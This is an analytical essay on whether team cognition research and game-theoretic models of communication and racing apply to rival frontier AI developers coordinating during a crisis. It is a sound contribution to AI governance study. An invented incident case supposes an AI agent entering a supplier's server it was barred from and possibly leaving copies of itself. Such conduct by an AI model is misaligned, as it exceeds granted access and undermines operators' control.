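# Whether findings about team cognition apply to rival AI developers

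## What team cognition research found and which teams it studied

Team cognition is the knowledge that a team's members hold between them, including how they organise it and who holds which part. Psychologists began to study it around 1990, when Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, who worked with military teams, noticed that expert crews could often coordinate without speaking. They proposed that the members already had similar pictures of the job and of each other, so each could predict what a teammate would do next. Later researchers applied the idea to medicine, software development and nuclear power (*Evaluating shared mental model measures*).

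Team cognition is relevant to AI because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may have to coordinate at short notice during a crunch period. This is the short period just before transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and society about as much as industrialisation did), when people must make important decisions fast. Expert crews do well when they have no time to confer, but their members want the same outcome and answer to the same command, whereas AI companies compete with each other.

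### Shared mental models and transactive memory

A mental model is a person's understanding of what a system is for, how it behaves and what it will probably do next. People have a shared mental model when they understand a task, a situation or how they work together in similar ways. Researchers usually separate models of the task, which cover equipment, procedures and priorities, from models of teamwork, which cover roles and how members deal with each other. Members can agree closely about the task and still have quite different ideas about who should do what.

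Transactive memory is knowledge of who knows what. It helps a team whose members have different expertise because each member knows whom to ask. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), treat transactive memory and shared mental models as the two main strands of the field. They found that the two had been studied almost separately, with only four of the 65 studies they collected measuring both. In a 2017 update, *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues illustrate the difference with office teams. A sales team has a shared model if all its members regard the same minimum profit as success. A design team has transactive memory if everyone knows which colleague handles interface problems and which handles hardware.

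### How researchers measure a mental model

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they reconstruct it from people's answers. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) divides this work into drawing out what people know, representing how they connect it, and comparing the results across the team. In the 23 studies it pooled, methods that captured how people link their beliefs predicted how well teams worked together, while plain agreement scales, which record only the beliefs, did not. Both kinds of method predicted performance.

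Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, used a method of the second kind on 71 combat teams in the Singapore Army. Each team had seven or eight soldiers, most of them new conscripts, with a sergeant in charge. Ten weeks after the army formed the teams, the researchers gave every soldier 14 statements about tasks and equipment, for example that members understand the battlefield situation. The soldiers rated how closely the two statements in each of the 91 possible pairs were related, on a scale from 1 to 7, then did the same for 91 pairs of statements about teamwork.

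A program called Pathfinder turned each soldier's ratings into a network, with the statements as points and close relations as links. It keeps a direct link between two statements only if no indirect route between them is shorter. Suppose a soldier rates A and B at distance 1, B and C at 3, and A and C at 5, where lower numbers mean closer relations. The route from A to C through B has length 4, so Pathfinder drops the direct link between A and C and keeps the other two.

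Pathfinder scores the similarity of two networks by dividing the number of links they share by the number of distinct links across both. If one network has four links and another has only three of those four, the score is 3 / 4, or 0.75. Identical networks score 1 and networks with no link in common score 0. Lim and Klein measured a team's similarity, meaning how alike its members' models are, by averaging the scores of all pairs of members. To measure accuracy, meaning how close the models are to an expert's or to the facts, they asked three army captains to rate the same statements, averaged the captains' models and scored each soldier against the result.

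Three weeks later the army sent the teams round a one-day circuit in the jungle, where their tasks included laying an ambush, securing a road junction and evacuating casualties. Assessors rated the speed and quality of the work. Performance correlated at 0.29 with the similarity of teammates' taskwork models and at 0.42 with the accuracy of those models. For teamwork models, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.23. The three battalions had different commanders, trainers and assessors. After Lim and Klein controlled for differences between the battalions, the two taskwork measures explained a further 19 per cent of the variation in performance and the two teamwork measures 10 per cent. With the same controls, teamwork similarity alone fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers had also expected similarity to help more when the models were accurate. They found no sign of this,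 though 71 teams is a small sample for detecting such an effect.

Agreement was low, with an average similarity of only 0.20 for both kinds of model. Two networks of 15 links each would score 0.20 if they shared five links. The three captains averaged 0.71 with one another on taskwork. In one team whose scores Lim and Klein print in full, the pairs ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. So even soldiers who had lived and trained together for ten weeks were far from thinking alike, and the differences in overlap between teams that tracked performance were modest.

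The method has limits that would matter more outside an army. The researchers choose the statements, so they can miss a concept that matters to the people they are studying. The links show only relatedness, not cause. The scores also depend on honest answers, which a company that guards its plans would have reason to withhold.

### What the pooled studies show

The 2010 analysis and its 2017 update are meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate. Both relate team cognition to process (how well members plan, coordinate and back each other up) and to performance (how well the team does its job). Correcting for unreliable measurement raised the correlations somewhat. In the 2010 analysis, for instance, the observed correlation with performance was 0.33 and the corrected one was 0.38.

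| | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 65 | 128 |
| All team cognition, with process | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| All team cognition, with performance | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Shared mental models, with process | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Transactive memory, with process | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Shared mental models, with performance | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Transactive memory, with performance | 0.44 | 0.29 |

A correlation of 0.38 means that team cognition accounts for about 14 per cent of the differences in performance between teams. Some of that overlaps with other qualities of good teams, so DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus first predicted performance from team cohesion and the quality of the team's process, which together explained 11.6 per cent of the variation. Adding cognition raised the total to 18.4 per cent. The same analysis in 2017 showed a rise from 11.7 to 16.7 per cent. These gains are useful, but team cognition leaves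 most of the variation in performance unexplained.

The overall figures barely changed between the two analyses, but transactive memory predicted performance better than shared models did in 2010 and worse in 2017. Since the update kept the older studies, the newer ones must have found a much weaker link between transactive memory and performance. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that today's teams are more specialised and dispersed, and so depend more on a common view of the problem, though they more or less admit that this is a guess. The update also reports 4,943 teams in the whole database but 7,775 in the analysis of performance alone, so either some teams were counted more than once or one of the totals is wrong.

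DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also looked for conditions that strengthen or weaken the relationship. One was interdependence, the degree to which members rely on each other for information, resources and results. Shared models predicted performance better in moderately interdependent teams (0.38) than in highly interdependent ones (0.28), but they predicted process better in highly interdependent teams (0.34) than in moderately interdependent ones (0.21). Another was the type of team. The correlation between shared models and performance was 0.25 for action teams, such as combat or sports teams, 0.40 for teams that mainly make decisions, and 0.52 for project teams, though the last figure comes from three studies with 100 teams in total. People handling an AI crisis would be more like a decision-making team than an action team, so this evidence is mildly encouraging. The 2017 update did not repeat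 either breakdown.

These findings do not establish causation. Many of the studies measured cognition and performance at the same time, and teams that work well together may come to think alike as a result. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus say that they do not address causality. They cite the view of team researchers Steve Kozlowski and Daniel Ilgen that repeated interaction produces shared structures, which then guide later interaction. If so, parties that seldom work together lack the usual way of forming shared models.

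### What the studied teams had that rivals lack

In this research, a team has a common purpose by definition. Mathieu et al. (2019), a review of work on team effectiveness, adopts a definition under which members "possess one or more common goals" and depend on each other for workflow, goals and outcomes. Bell and Kozlowski (2010), in *Work teams*, also require common goals, and the definition in an earlier review by Mathieu et al. (2008) places the team inside an organisation. Two rival companies don't meet these definitions, so team researchers were unlikely to study them.

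Besides a common goal, the Singapore teams had one leader, whom the army appointed. They shared rewards and penalties, since a team that did badly on the circuit had to go back for more training. Members could talk freely and spent most of their time together. They had trained together on the same programme and would stay in the same teams for two years. The questionnaire's teamwork statements depended on such conditions, for example that members trust each other, communicate openly and accept the leader's decisions. Several of these statements would hardly make sense if the staff of two rival companies were asked about each other.

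Laboratory teams were often two or three people who met for a short, simple task. They had little history together but still worked for a joint result. The 2010 analysis also contains rare hints of something closer to bargaining. In one study, Swaab and colleagues asked people whether they understood "the other parties' problems and solutions".

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus coded interdependence as "low" only for groups whose members worked mostly alone and whose goals, feedback and rewards were mainly individual, and they found no study of such a group. Their "moderate" category, where shared mental models did well, covers teams with a mixture of individual and team goals. Members of these teams have their own targets, but a colleague's success does not normally come at their expense, as it often does between companies competing for the same customers. The favourable figure for moderate interdependence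 is therefore weak support for extending the findings to rivals.

### Who would have to coordinate in a crunch period

The parties in a crunch period would include frontier developers in more than one country; the governments that regulate them, buy from them or fear falling behind; and independent researchers who test models or study their risks. They might have to agree on what counts as a warning sign in a model's behaviour, whether to delay a training run or release, whom to tell when somebody steals a model or loses control of one, and who has the authority to order a halt. Each pair of parties lacks a different set of the conditions that the studied teams had.

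| Pair | Common goal | One leader | Shared rewards | Free communication | Training together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | In part: both want to avoid a disaster, each wants to lead | No | Mostly no | No: trade secrets and competition law | Not as a routine |
| Developer and its own government | In part | In part: the state can compel some things | In part | Limited on both sides by secrecy | Occasional |
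| Two rival governments | In part: neither wants an accident | No | Mostly no | No: classified information | No |
| Developer and independent researcher | Often on safety, less on release dates | No | No | Limited by confidentiality terms | Rare |
| Government and independent researcher | Often | No | In part | Limited by secrecy on the government's side | Rare |

The relationship between a developer and its own government comes closest to a team, because the government can give some orders and both lose if a national emergency goes badly. The difficulty there is more likely to be accuracy, since officials' understanding of a new model may be months behind the company's. Independent researchers often share a developer's stated aim of safety, but they rely on the developer for access and may have promised not to repeat what they learn. Two rival governments lack nearly everything in the table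 except a shared interest in avoiding accidents.

Rivals have some sources of common understanding that a table of this kind doesn't show. AI researchers read the same papers, use the same public tests and move between employers, so the staff of competing developers may already hold fairly similar models of the task. Their models of each other are probably much poorer. A safety team at one company may know quite well what a dangerous test result looks like but have no idea whether its counterpart at another would stop a training run over it. If the 2017 figures are a guide, knowledge of each other is unfortunately the more valuable kind. Cognition about the team correlated with process at 0.42 and with performance at 0.36, compared with 0.32 and 0.30 for cognition about the task.

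### Identical, overlapping and compatible models

How much rivals would need to have in common depends on what "shared" means. *Reflections on shared cognition* (Cannon-Bowers and Salas, 2001) listed that among the field's fundamental open questions. Identical mental models contain the same concepts and links and score 1 on Pathfinder's measure, but practically no team has them. Overlapping models, like those of the Singapore soldiers, have some links in common. Compatible models differ but lead the people who hold them to expect, and act on, the same course of events.

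Suppose two AI developers each learn that a new model has failed the same security test. Managers at one company worry that the model could escape their control, while managers at the other worry about lawsuits. Their mental models may share few links between concepts, but they are compatible if both groups expect a failed test to delay the release at each company, and both do delay. Two groups of engineers, however, may agree on nearly every technical point but disagree about whether a failed test means stopping or patching, and they will then act differently on the same news. A similarity score would rank the engineers above the managers because it measures how much their mental models overlap. Only a study of what people expect and do can show whether those models are compatible.

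Compatible models are the more realistic aim for parties that guard information, because the parties need to agree on only a few expectations and can keep most of what they know private. They differ from cross-understanding, in which each party understands the other's model whether or not it agrees with it. Two parties can have compatible models by luck, without either knowing why the other acts as it does, and those models may stop being compatible when the situation changes.

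Lim and Klein quote an earlier warning that teammates may share a view of their situation and still be wrong about it. Companies with compatible expectations can be wrong too. If every developer expects the others to treat a certain test as decisive, and the test misses the real danger, they will all go ahead.

Transactive memory poses a different problem for rivals. They could easily build a directory of contacts, because knowing whom to call at another company gives away few secrets. But the standard questionnaire for transactive memory, by Kyle Lewis, covers specialisation and also whether members coordinate smoothly and find each other's knowledge credible. Team members can usually trust a colleague's answer, but a company that calls a competitor to ask whether a reported danger is real has to consider that the competitor might gain from a false answer.

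## Theories of coordination without a common goal

A company that doubts a competitor's answers could still work with it if the two could act together without agreeing on much. Some organisation theorists and sociologists argue that people do this routinely. Other researchers expect such arrangements to fail once the parties find they see the problem differently, or think the parties must at least agree to cooperate.

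### Different reasons for the same action

In a debate about how much shared meaning an organisation needs, Donnellon, Gray and Bougon (1986) argued that its members can act together while interpreting events differently, provided that they communicate. Communication lets them create equifinal meaning, interpretations that differ but lead to the same action. For example, three members of a hospital committee might vote to close a ward for a week, one because she thinks it is dangerous, another to save money and the third to embarrass the managers.

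Donnellon and colleagues identified four ways people create and sustain equifinal meaning. Metaphor gives colleagues a picture that each can fill in privately, as when a member calls the ward a leaking ship. Logical argument leads people to the action by reasoning, and affect modulation raises or lowers the feeling they attach to it. Linguistic indirection means hinting, so that nobody has to state a reason that others would reject.

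Equifinal meaning resembles compatible models, except that people create it by talking. It could appeal to rivals because nobody has to reveal a motive. But vague language also hides when people's different reasons will lead them to disagree. Suppose two members agree to close a ward, one because she fears an infection and the other to save money. If an inspector declares the ward safe, the first will want it reopened and the second will not. Donnellon and colleagues were also writing about members of an organisation, who usually have reasons to stay in it after a disagreement.

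### Shared objects and shared methods

Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied people with much looser ties who contributed to the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, between 1907 and 1939. Annie Alexander founded and funded the museum because she wanted a record of the state's disappearing wildlife. Joseph Grinnell, its first director, wanted evidence for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and hoped to support conservation, trappers wanted money, and the university wanted prestige. Star and Griesemer concluded that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation".

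One of their two explanations for the museum's success was that Grinnell standardised the methods. Collectors had to record exactly where they caught an animal, including the county and altitude, and number everything from an expedition in a single series. An amateur could do this without knowing any evolutionary theory, and a biologist could use the results. Because the rules covered how to collect but not why, differences of belief rarely got in the way. Grinnell couldn't demand too much, though. In 1911 Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to stop trappers from hitting animals on the head, which broke the skulls, and that they resented the extra care she asked for in skinning.

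The other explanation was boundary objects, which are things that several groups use in common while understanding them differently. They have a loose meaning in joint use and a precise one within each group. Star and Griesemer distinguished four kinds:

- repositories, such as the museum's collection, from which each group takes what it needs;
- ideal types, such as the concept of a species, which describe no single case exactly and so fit many;
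- coincident boundaries, such as the outline of California, which collectors filled with trails and campsites and biologists with ecological zones;
- standardised forms, such as the one that collectors completed for each animal.

The museum had advantages that rival AI developers lack. Many participants shared the goal of preserving California's nature, and the others took part for money. Alexander approved spending and could hire and fire the staff. Star and Griesemer also limit their claim to cases where "a state of war does not prevail", although they give the United States government and the Mafia as an example of two groups that manage to negotiate.

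A 1907 letter from Grinnell to Alexander suggests a further limit. He wanted the museum's own staff to analyse a set of mammals from Alaska because the work would strengthen the museum, though he admitted that the federal Biological Survey would do it faster. Boundary objects helped people who wanted different things from the museum work together, but when another institution wanted scientific authority too, Grinnell preferred to keep the work in-house. AI companies that each want to lead the field are likewise competing for the same thing.

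Star later warned, in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), that people had reduced the idea of boundary objects to flexible interpretation and neglected the working arrangements around the object. A document that several companies sign and read differently would therefore not qualify unless somebody turned it into forms and routines that each company's staff could use. Star added that boundary objects are not useful at every scale.

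### Knowing how the other side thinks

*Cross-understanding* (Huber and Lewis, 2010) presents a theory about members of the same group. They have cross-understanding when they know one another's mental models, whether or not they share them. This includes knowing what the others know, what they believe about cause and effect, which issues they are sensitive to, and which means and ends they prefer. Huber and Lewis expected cross-understanding to help because members can explain things in terms that others will grasp, avoid needless quarrels and anticipate what colleagues will do.

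*Getting to know you* (Janardhanan, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) studied 859 business students in about 160 teams of three to six. Each team ran a simulated company for eight rounds, competing with other teams in its class, and much of the students' course grade depended on the results. After six weeks the students rated how well they understood each teammate's knowledge, causal beliefs, sensitivities and preferences. A team's average rating correlated at 0.21 with its final performance, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in performance between teams. It correlated at 0.10 with how well members later did on their own.

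The researchers also asked why some teams developed more cross-understanding than others. Before the simulation, they measured members' goal orientation, a fairly stable tendency to pursue one kind of aim. People with a learning orientation want to master a task, while people with a performance orientation want to prove that they are competent or avoid looking incompetent. Learning-oriented teams understood each other better, which improved their performance in the simulation. But this indirect effect was not detectable when performance orientation was high. Among teams with little fear of looking incompetent, each extra point of learning orientation added an estimated 37.9 points to performance through cross-understanding. Among teams with great fear of looking incompetent, the estimate was 4.9 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

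This is modest evidence, even for teams. The students rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they were right. They gave their ratings halfway through the competition, after seeing several rounds of results, so success may have made members of successful teams feel that they understood each other. Meslec and Graff (2015), in *Being open matters*, had found a similar link between cross-understanding and performance among 156 students in 37 teams.

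The result about goal orientation is more useful for rivals. Janardhanan and colleagues suggest that people who are anxious about others' judgments share only what makes them look good. Companies watched by investors and regulators probably do this more than students do. The teams in the study competed, but the researchers asked students only about their own teammates, so the study can't show whether understanding a competitor helps.

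### Why different views may defeat a joint effort

Cronin and Weingart (2007), in *Representational gaps, information processing, and conflict in functionally diverse teams*, were less hopeful about teams of people from different professions. A representational gap is a difference between teammates' ideas of what the team must do to succeed. An engineer may think a good product is one that never breaks, while a marketing manager thinks it is one that reaches the shops by December. Each will think the other's sensible proposals are mistakes, because they are trying to solve what Cronin and Weingart call "essentially incompatible problems". Wudaru and Prencipe (2026) apply the term to routines and goals as well as tasks.

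Representational gaps don't always do harm. In 2008 Weingart, Todorova and Cronin surveyed 21 teams of design, engineering and business students. They found that conflict can improve performance and creativity, according to *Conflict May Enhance Team Performance* in strategy+business. Cronin and Weingart also write of opportunities as well as threats in *Conflict across representational gaps* (2019). New ideas are useful to people designing a product, but in an emergency a prompt, predictable response may matter more. Better explanation might close a gap between an engineer and a marketing manager who both want the product to sell, but it won't remove a conflict of interest between rival companies.

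Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, define joint activity as work in which the parties intend to cooperate and each one's actions depend on the other's. The parties must be able to predict each other, let each other redirect their actions, and have common ground, which is the knowledge and assumptions that each can rely on the other to have. The concept comes from Herbert Clark, who argued in *Common ground* (1996) that people can do nothing jointly without it.

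Klein and colleagues argue that joint activity depends on a usually unspoken agreement they call the Basic Compact. The parties agree to give up some short-term aims, repair misunderstandings and warn each other before dropping out. They need not share any goal except to cooperate so that each can reach its own. Drivers on a motorway are strangers who share no plan and mostly want to protect themselves, but traffic rules and brake lights make them predictable to each other. A driver rushing someone to hospital can switch on the emergency lights to warn others not to expect the usual behaviour.

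The parties have to make this agreement directly with each other. In one example, Bob wants to follow Alice's car home from a party because he doesn't know the way, and a third person arranges it. Bob isn't sure that Alice has agreed, so when she turns down several side streets, he may decide that she is lost and leave, while she circles back to look for him. Two companies that each make a promise to a government could be in a similar position, since neither has heard the other commit.

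Misunderstandings can grow even when everyone wants the same outcome. On a flight from Dallas to Miami, a dispatcher changed the route to avoid thunderstorms and briefed the captain. A controller in another region, who lacked full weather information, put the plane back on its original route. The captain accepted this because he assumed the controller knew about the storms. The dispatcher, who was handling about 30 other planes, thought he had settled the matter. The plane circled until it ran low on fuel and then flew through the storms. Klein and colleagues regard this as a typical pattern, in which one party assumes another knows something, the other doesn't know enough to ask, and the first takes the silence as confirmation. They chose their cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

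### Four things that parties could share

These theories are easier to compare if we separate facts about the situation, procedures, knowledge of how the other side thinks, and goals. None of the theorists makes this division, so the entries below are inferences from what they wrote.

| | Facts | Procedures | How the other side thinks | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifinal meaning | People must notice the same event but can interpret it differently | They must agree on the action | Helpful to a speaker choosing words | Can differ |
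| Boundary objects | Shared in a standard form | Essential | Matters to whoever designs the forms | Can differ if the work suits every group or somebody pays |
| Cross-understanding | Beliefs can differ if each side knows the other's | Useful | Essential | Can differ if each side knows the other's |
| Representational gaps | Insufficient, since each side fits them to a different problem | Fragile when a case needs interpretation | May expose a gap without closing it | Different ideas of success cause conflict |
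| Joint activity | Enough for prediction, with constant repair | Rules and signals can replace acquaintance | Enough for prediction | Can differ if each side puts cooperation above some short-term aims |

Of the ways to coordinate without a common goal, procedures have the most support across these theories. Only Cronin and Weingart's account gives much reason to doubt them, because procedures can fail when a case doesn't fit the rules. The theories disagree most about the importance of knowing the other side, which is central to Huber and Lewis's account but was almost irrelevant to the museum's collectors.

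Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the kind of work involved. A collector could hand in a specimen without guessing what Grinnell would do next. Klein and colleagues would classify most of this collecting as parallel work, like that of army units that follow a common timetable but otherwise don't affect each other. AI companies could likewise report incidents in a common format, and standard procedures may be enough for that. A pause in training also requires some knowledge of how competitors will behave, because each company's willingness to stop depends on whether it expects the others to stop.

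### One severity scale, three purposes

In an invented case, two AI companies, Alder and Birch, and a government use the same four-level scale for incidents. Level 3 means an AI system got into computers its operators had put off limits. The company must then report the incident within a day and stop using the model for 48 hours. Alder uses the scale to reassure customers, so it likes low scores. Birch uses it to tell engineers when to drop other work, and the government uses it to decide when to send inspectors.

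During a test, one of Alder's AI agents enters a supplier's server and reads a file. Alder scores the incident at 3 on a shared incident scale and stops using the model to protect its reputation. Birch, which has the same supplier, checks its own systems, and the government sends an inspector. The scale has worked as a boundary object, since all three parties have responded usefully without agreeing on what it is for.

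Alder and Birch could also score the same facts differently. Alder's staff might blame the supplier's weak password and call the incident an ordinary security lapse at level 2, while Birch's staff would see a model that had exceeded its limits. This would be a representational gap, and sending both groups the same log would not close it.

Developers can also misunderstand each other when they use the same word differently. Alder reports that it has "contained" the incident, meaning that it has shut the agent down. Birch takes this to mean that Alder has also searched for any copies the agent left behind, so it doesn't ask. Klein and colleagues describe a similar misunderstanding over the word "presentation", which meant the slides and an exercise to one colleague but only the slides to another.

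Cross-understanding makes a third problem worse. Once Alder knows that the government treats level 3 as a reason for an inspection, it has a reason to choose level 2. The government can work this out, so it starts to suspect that every 2 is really a 3, and the scores become less informative for everyone.

Forms like Grinnell's could partly remedy this. His collectors recorded places and dates and did not have to decide what a specimen proved. An incident form could ask which computers the agent reached, for how long, and what the company checked afterwards, and each party could then work out its own score. Alder would have less room to shade its judgment, though it could still omit facts, and Birch would learn more about Alder's systems. As with the emergency lights, the companies could also agree on a signal that one of them can't report for the moment, so that the others don't mistake silence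 for safety.

### When understanding a rival helps to exploit it

Huber and Lewis were writing about groups whose members gain from each other's success. Each part of a mental model that helps a colleague could also help a competitor. If Alder knows which facts Birch lacks, it can keep a warning to itself. If it knows Birch trusts one particular test, it can publish a good result on that test and omit its results on others. If it knows Birch's directors fear bad publicity, it can leak embarrassing stories. If it knows Birch will stop training whenever there is serious doubt, it can encourage the doubt while continuing its own training.

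Whether accurate understanding helps both companies therefore depends on what they want. If each would prefer that both stop, learning this about the other may let them stop, whereas ignorance could make both race out of fear. If Alder would most like to continue while Birch stops, knowing Birch better helps Alder judge when it can do that. Birch can foresee this and hide how cautious it is, and then little cross-understanding will develop. A danger that would hurt Alder as much as Birch reduces Alder's temptation to continue only if Alder believes in the danger.

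The Basic Compact offers limited protection. Klein and colleagues discuss parties that abandon a joint activity without telling the others, but they treat this mainly as a failure of signalling, whereas a rival may hide its withdrawal on purpose. They also observe that on a motorway it is easier to confirm that someone has broken the rules than that everyone is following them, because nothing unusual happens when people drive well. Similarly, a company that secretly continues a training run can look the same from outside as one that has stopped.

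Lapses are easier to notice when the parties depend on each other closely. Klein and colleagues contrast the centre and quarterback in American football with the two offensive tackles, who depend on each other much less. Companies keeping to a pause are more like the tackles, because one company's work doesn't fail when another cheats.

Birch could limit the risk by telling Alder only what it will do at level 3 and whose approval it needs, and keeping its release plans and its directors' worries private. Alder could then predict Birch's response to an incident. But Alder would also know when Birch will stop competing, so Birch has good reason to make such a promise only if it can check whether Alder stops as well.

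## Formal models of what rivals tell each other and when it helps

Game theory can help work out when a promise like Birch's makes sense. A game theorist writes down what each side gains from every combination of choices, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side would gain by changing only its own. The answers depend on the payoffs the theorist starts with, so the method is best at showing which differences between situations matter.

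### When expectations decide the outcome

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each choose between racing and pacing, which means developing slowly enough for safety work to keep up. If both pace, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. A company that paces while the other races gets 0. The remaining payoff goes to a company that races while the other paces.

If that payoff is 3, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If Alder believes that Birch will pace with probability p, pacing gives Alder an average of 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p), or 4p, and racing gives it 3 × p + 2 × (1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is better when 4p exceeds 2 + p, which happens when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.8, Alder expects 3.2 from pacing and 2.8 from racing, but at p = 0.5 it expects 2 from pacing and 2.5 from racing.

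The same goes for Birch, so both companies will pace if they trust each other enough, and otherwise both will race. Both outcomes are stable, and in either one each company will have predicted the other correctly. A researcher who scored the two racing companies for similarity and accuracy, as Lim and Klein scored soldiers, would give them the highest possible scores, even though they lack a shared belief that both will pace.

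If racing alone has a payoff of 5, Alder's expected payoff from racing is 5 × p + 2 × (1 − p), or 2 + 3p. This is always more than the 4p it expects from pacing, because p would have to be at least 2 for pacing to match it, and a probability can't be more than 1. Even if Alder were certain that Birch would pace, it would race and get 5 instead of 4. A shared model doesn't help here, because only a change in the payoffs would lead Alder to pace, such as from a fine or a rival that quickly responds in kind.

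Outsiders can't easily tell which version of the game companies are in. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote two chief executives at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. Both could sincerely say this in either version, because joint pacing always has a payoff of 4 and joint racing always has a payoff of 2.

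Promises are also weak evidence. Even in the first version, a company that has secretly decided to race gets 3 if the other company paces and 2 if it doesn't, so it too wants the other to believe that both will pace.

### Messages that nobody can check

Economists call messages cheap talk when they are free to send and the receiver can't check them. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey when the parties' interests partly conflict. Their model has one sender, who knows a fact, and one receiver, who must act on it.

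Suppose Alder finds a flaw in a technique that Birch also uses. The flaw's seriousness is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Birch hears only what Alder says, then chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Birch wants its caution to match the seriousness, and its loss is the square of the difference. Alder benefits when Birch slows down, so it wants Birch's caution to exceed the seriousness by an amount b, called the bias. Alder's loss is the square of the difference between Birch's caution and the level Alder prefers. Both companies know b.

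Birch can't take an exact number at face value, because Alder would inflate it, but rough messages can still be honest. Alder might say only which of a few bands the flaw falls into, and Birch would respond with the midpoint of that band. This is stable only if Alder has no reason to name the wrong band. When the flaw lies at the cut between two bands, Alder's preferred level of caution must therefore be exactly halfway between Birch's two responses. This requires each band to be 4b wider than the one below it, where b is how much more caution Alder prefers than Birch does.

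If the lowest band has width w, then N bands fill the scale when N × w + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since w must be positive, the maximum number of credible messages is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

With b = 0.05, three messages are possible but four are not, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6 is below the limit of 1 and 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2 is above it. The three bands are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 wide, with cuts near 0.13 and 0.47. At the first cut, Alder would like Birch's caution to be about 0.18, midway between the 0.07 and 0.30 that Birch would choose.

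| Bias b | Most messages that can be credible | Cuts between them | Reduction in Birch's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0% |

Rivals can therefore communicate a good deal honestly when their conflict of interest is small, but not at all when it is moderate. The precision of a message also depends on whether the sender wants to exaggerate or understate. Alder has a motive to exaggerate, so its mild warnings are fairly exact, while its strongest warning covers more than half the scale. If Alder were reporting its own incident to a government and wanted less scrutiny, its reassurances would be vague and its severe warnings fairly exact.

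These are upper limits, because the model also has an equilibrium in which Birch ignores whatever Alder says and Alder has no reason to say anything informative. The model covers only one exchange. Companies that expect to deal with each other for years can punish exaggeration by no longer listening, but in a crunch period they may not expect many more exchanges.

### Information that others can check

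In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied sellers who can hide what they know but can't lie about it, because buyers can check any claim. Economists call this verifiable disclosure, and it can lead sellers to reveal everything they know, even when their interests conflict sharply with those of buyers.

Suppose AI companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers prefer high ones. If every company stayed silent, customers would assume each had the average score, 50, so every company above 50 would publish its score. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until customers took silence to mean a score of 0, and only a company with that score had nothing to gain by publishing.

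The result fails in several ways that are likely among AI developers. Publishing may harm a company, for instance because a detailed test report teaches competitors something. If the harm in effect lowers its score by 10 points, a company with a score of 20 would end up with 10 after publishing, which is also the average score of the companies below it. Companies that score under 20 therefore stay silent.

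Customers may also not know whether a company has a score at all. If only half the companies have run the test, any company that scores below about 41 can stay silent and pass as untested. That gives companies a reason to be vague about which tests they have run. Somebody must also be able to check the claims, which is one argument for outside evaluators. The audience has to draw the right conclusion from silence, which people in experiments on withholding don't always do.

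Races pose a further difficulty of their own, because disclosure unravels in this way only if it is clear which news is good. A developer may want investors to think that it is ahead and rivals to think that it is behind. A strong capability result then pleases investors but alarms rivals, so the developer's silence doesn't show whether it is hiding a strong result or a weak one.

### When knowing a rival's strength adds danger

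Even if companies could be persuaded to reveal their capabilities, it might not make anyone safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. To each team, its own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 minus enmity, so at an enmity of 1 losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

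The maximum capability shows how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If it is 2, the teams' skill varies over a range twice as large as the most that a team can gain by dropping every precaution. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
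|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first two rows, danger rises as teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions if it is weak, but a weak team seldom wins. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts precautions whenever the other team is close behind, and the leader always wins. In the third row, where skill matters little and hostility is moderate, it is safer for both capabilities to be public than for each team to know only its own. All three rows are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but no company could arrange that.

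*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxed the assumption that the best score always wins. In its model of races between states, the stronger competitor is only more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on how decisive the race is. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead after subtracting its safety effort wins about 65 per cent of the time, and one that is 0.5 ahead wins about 95 per cent.

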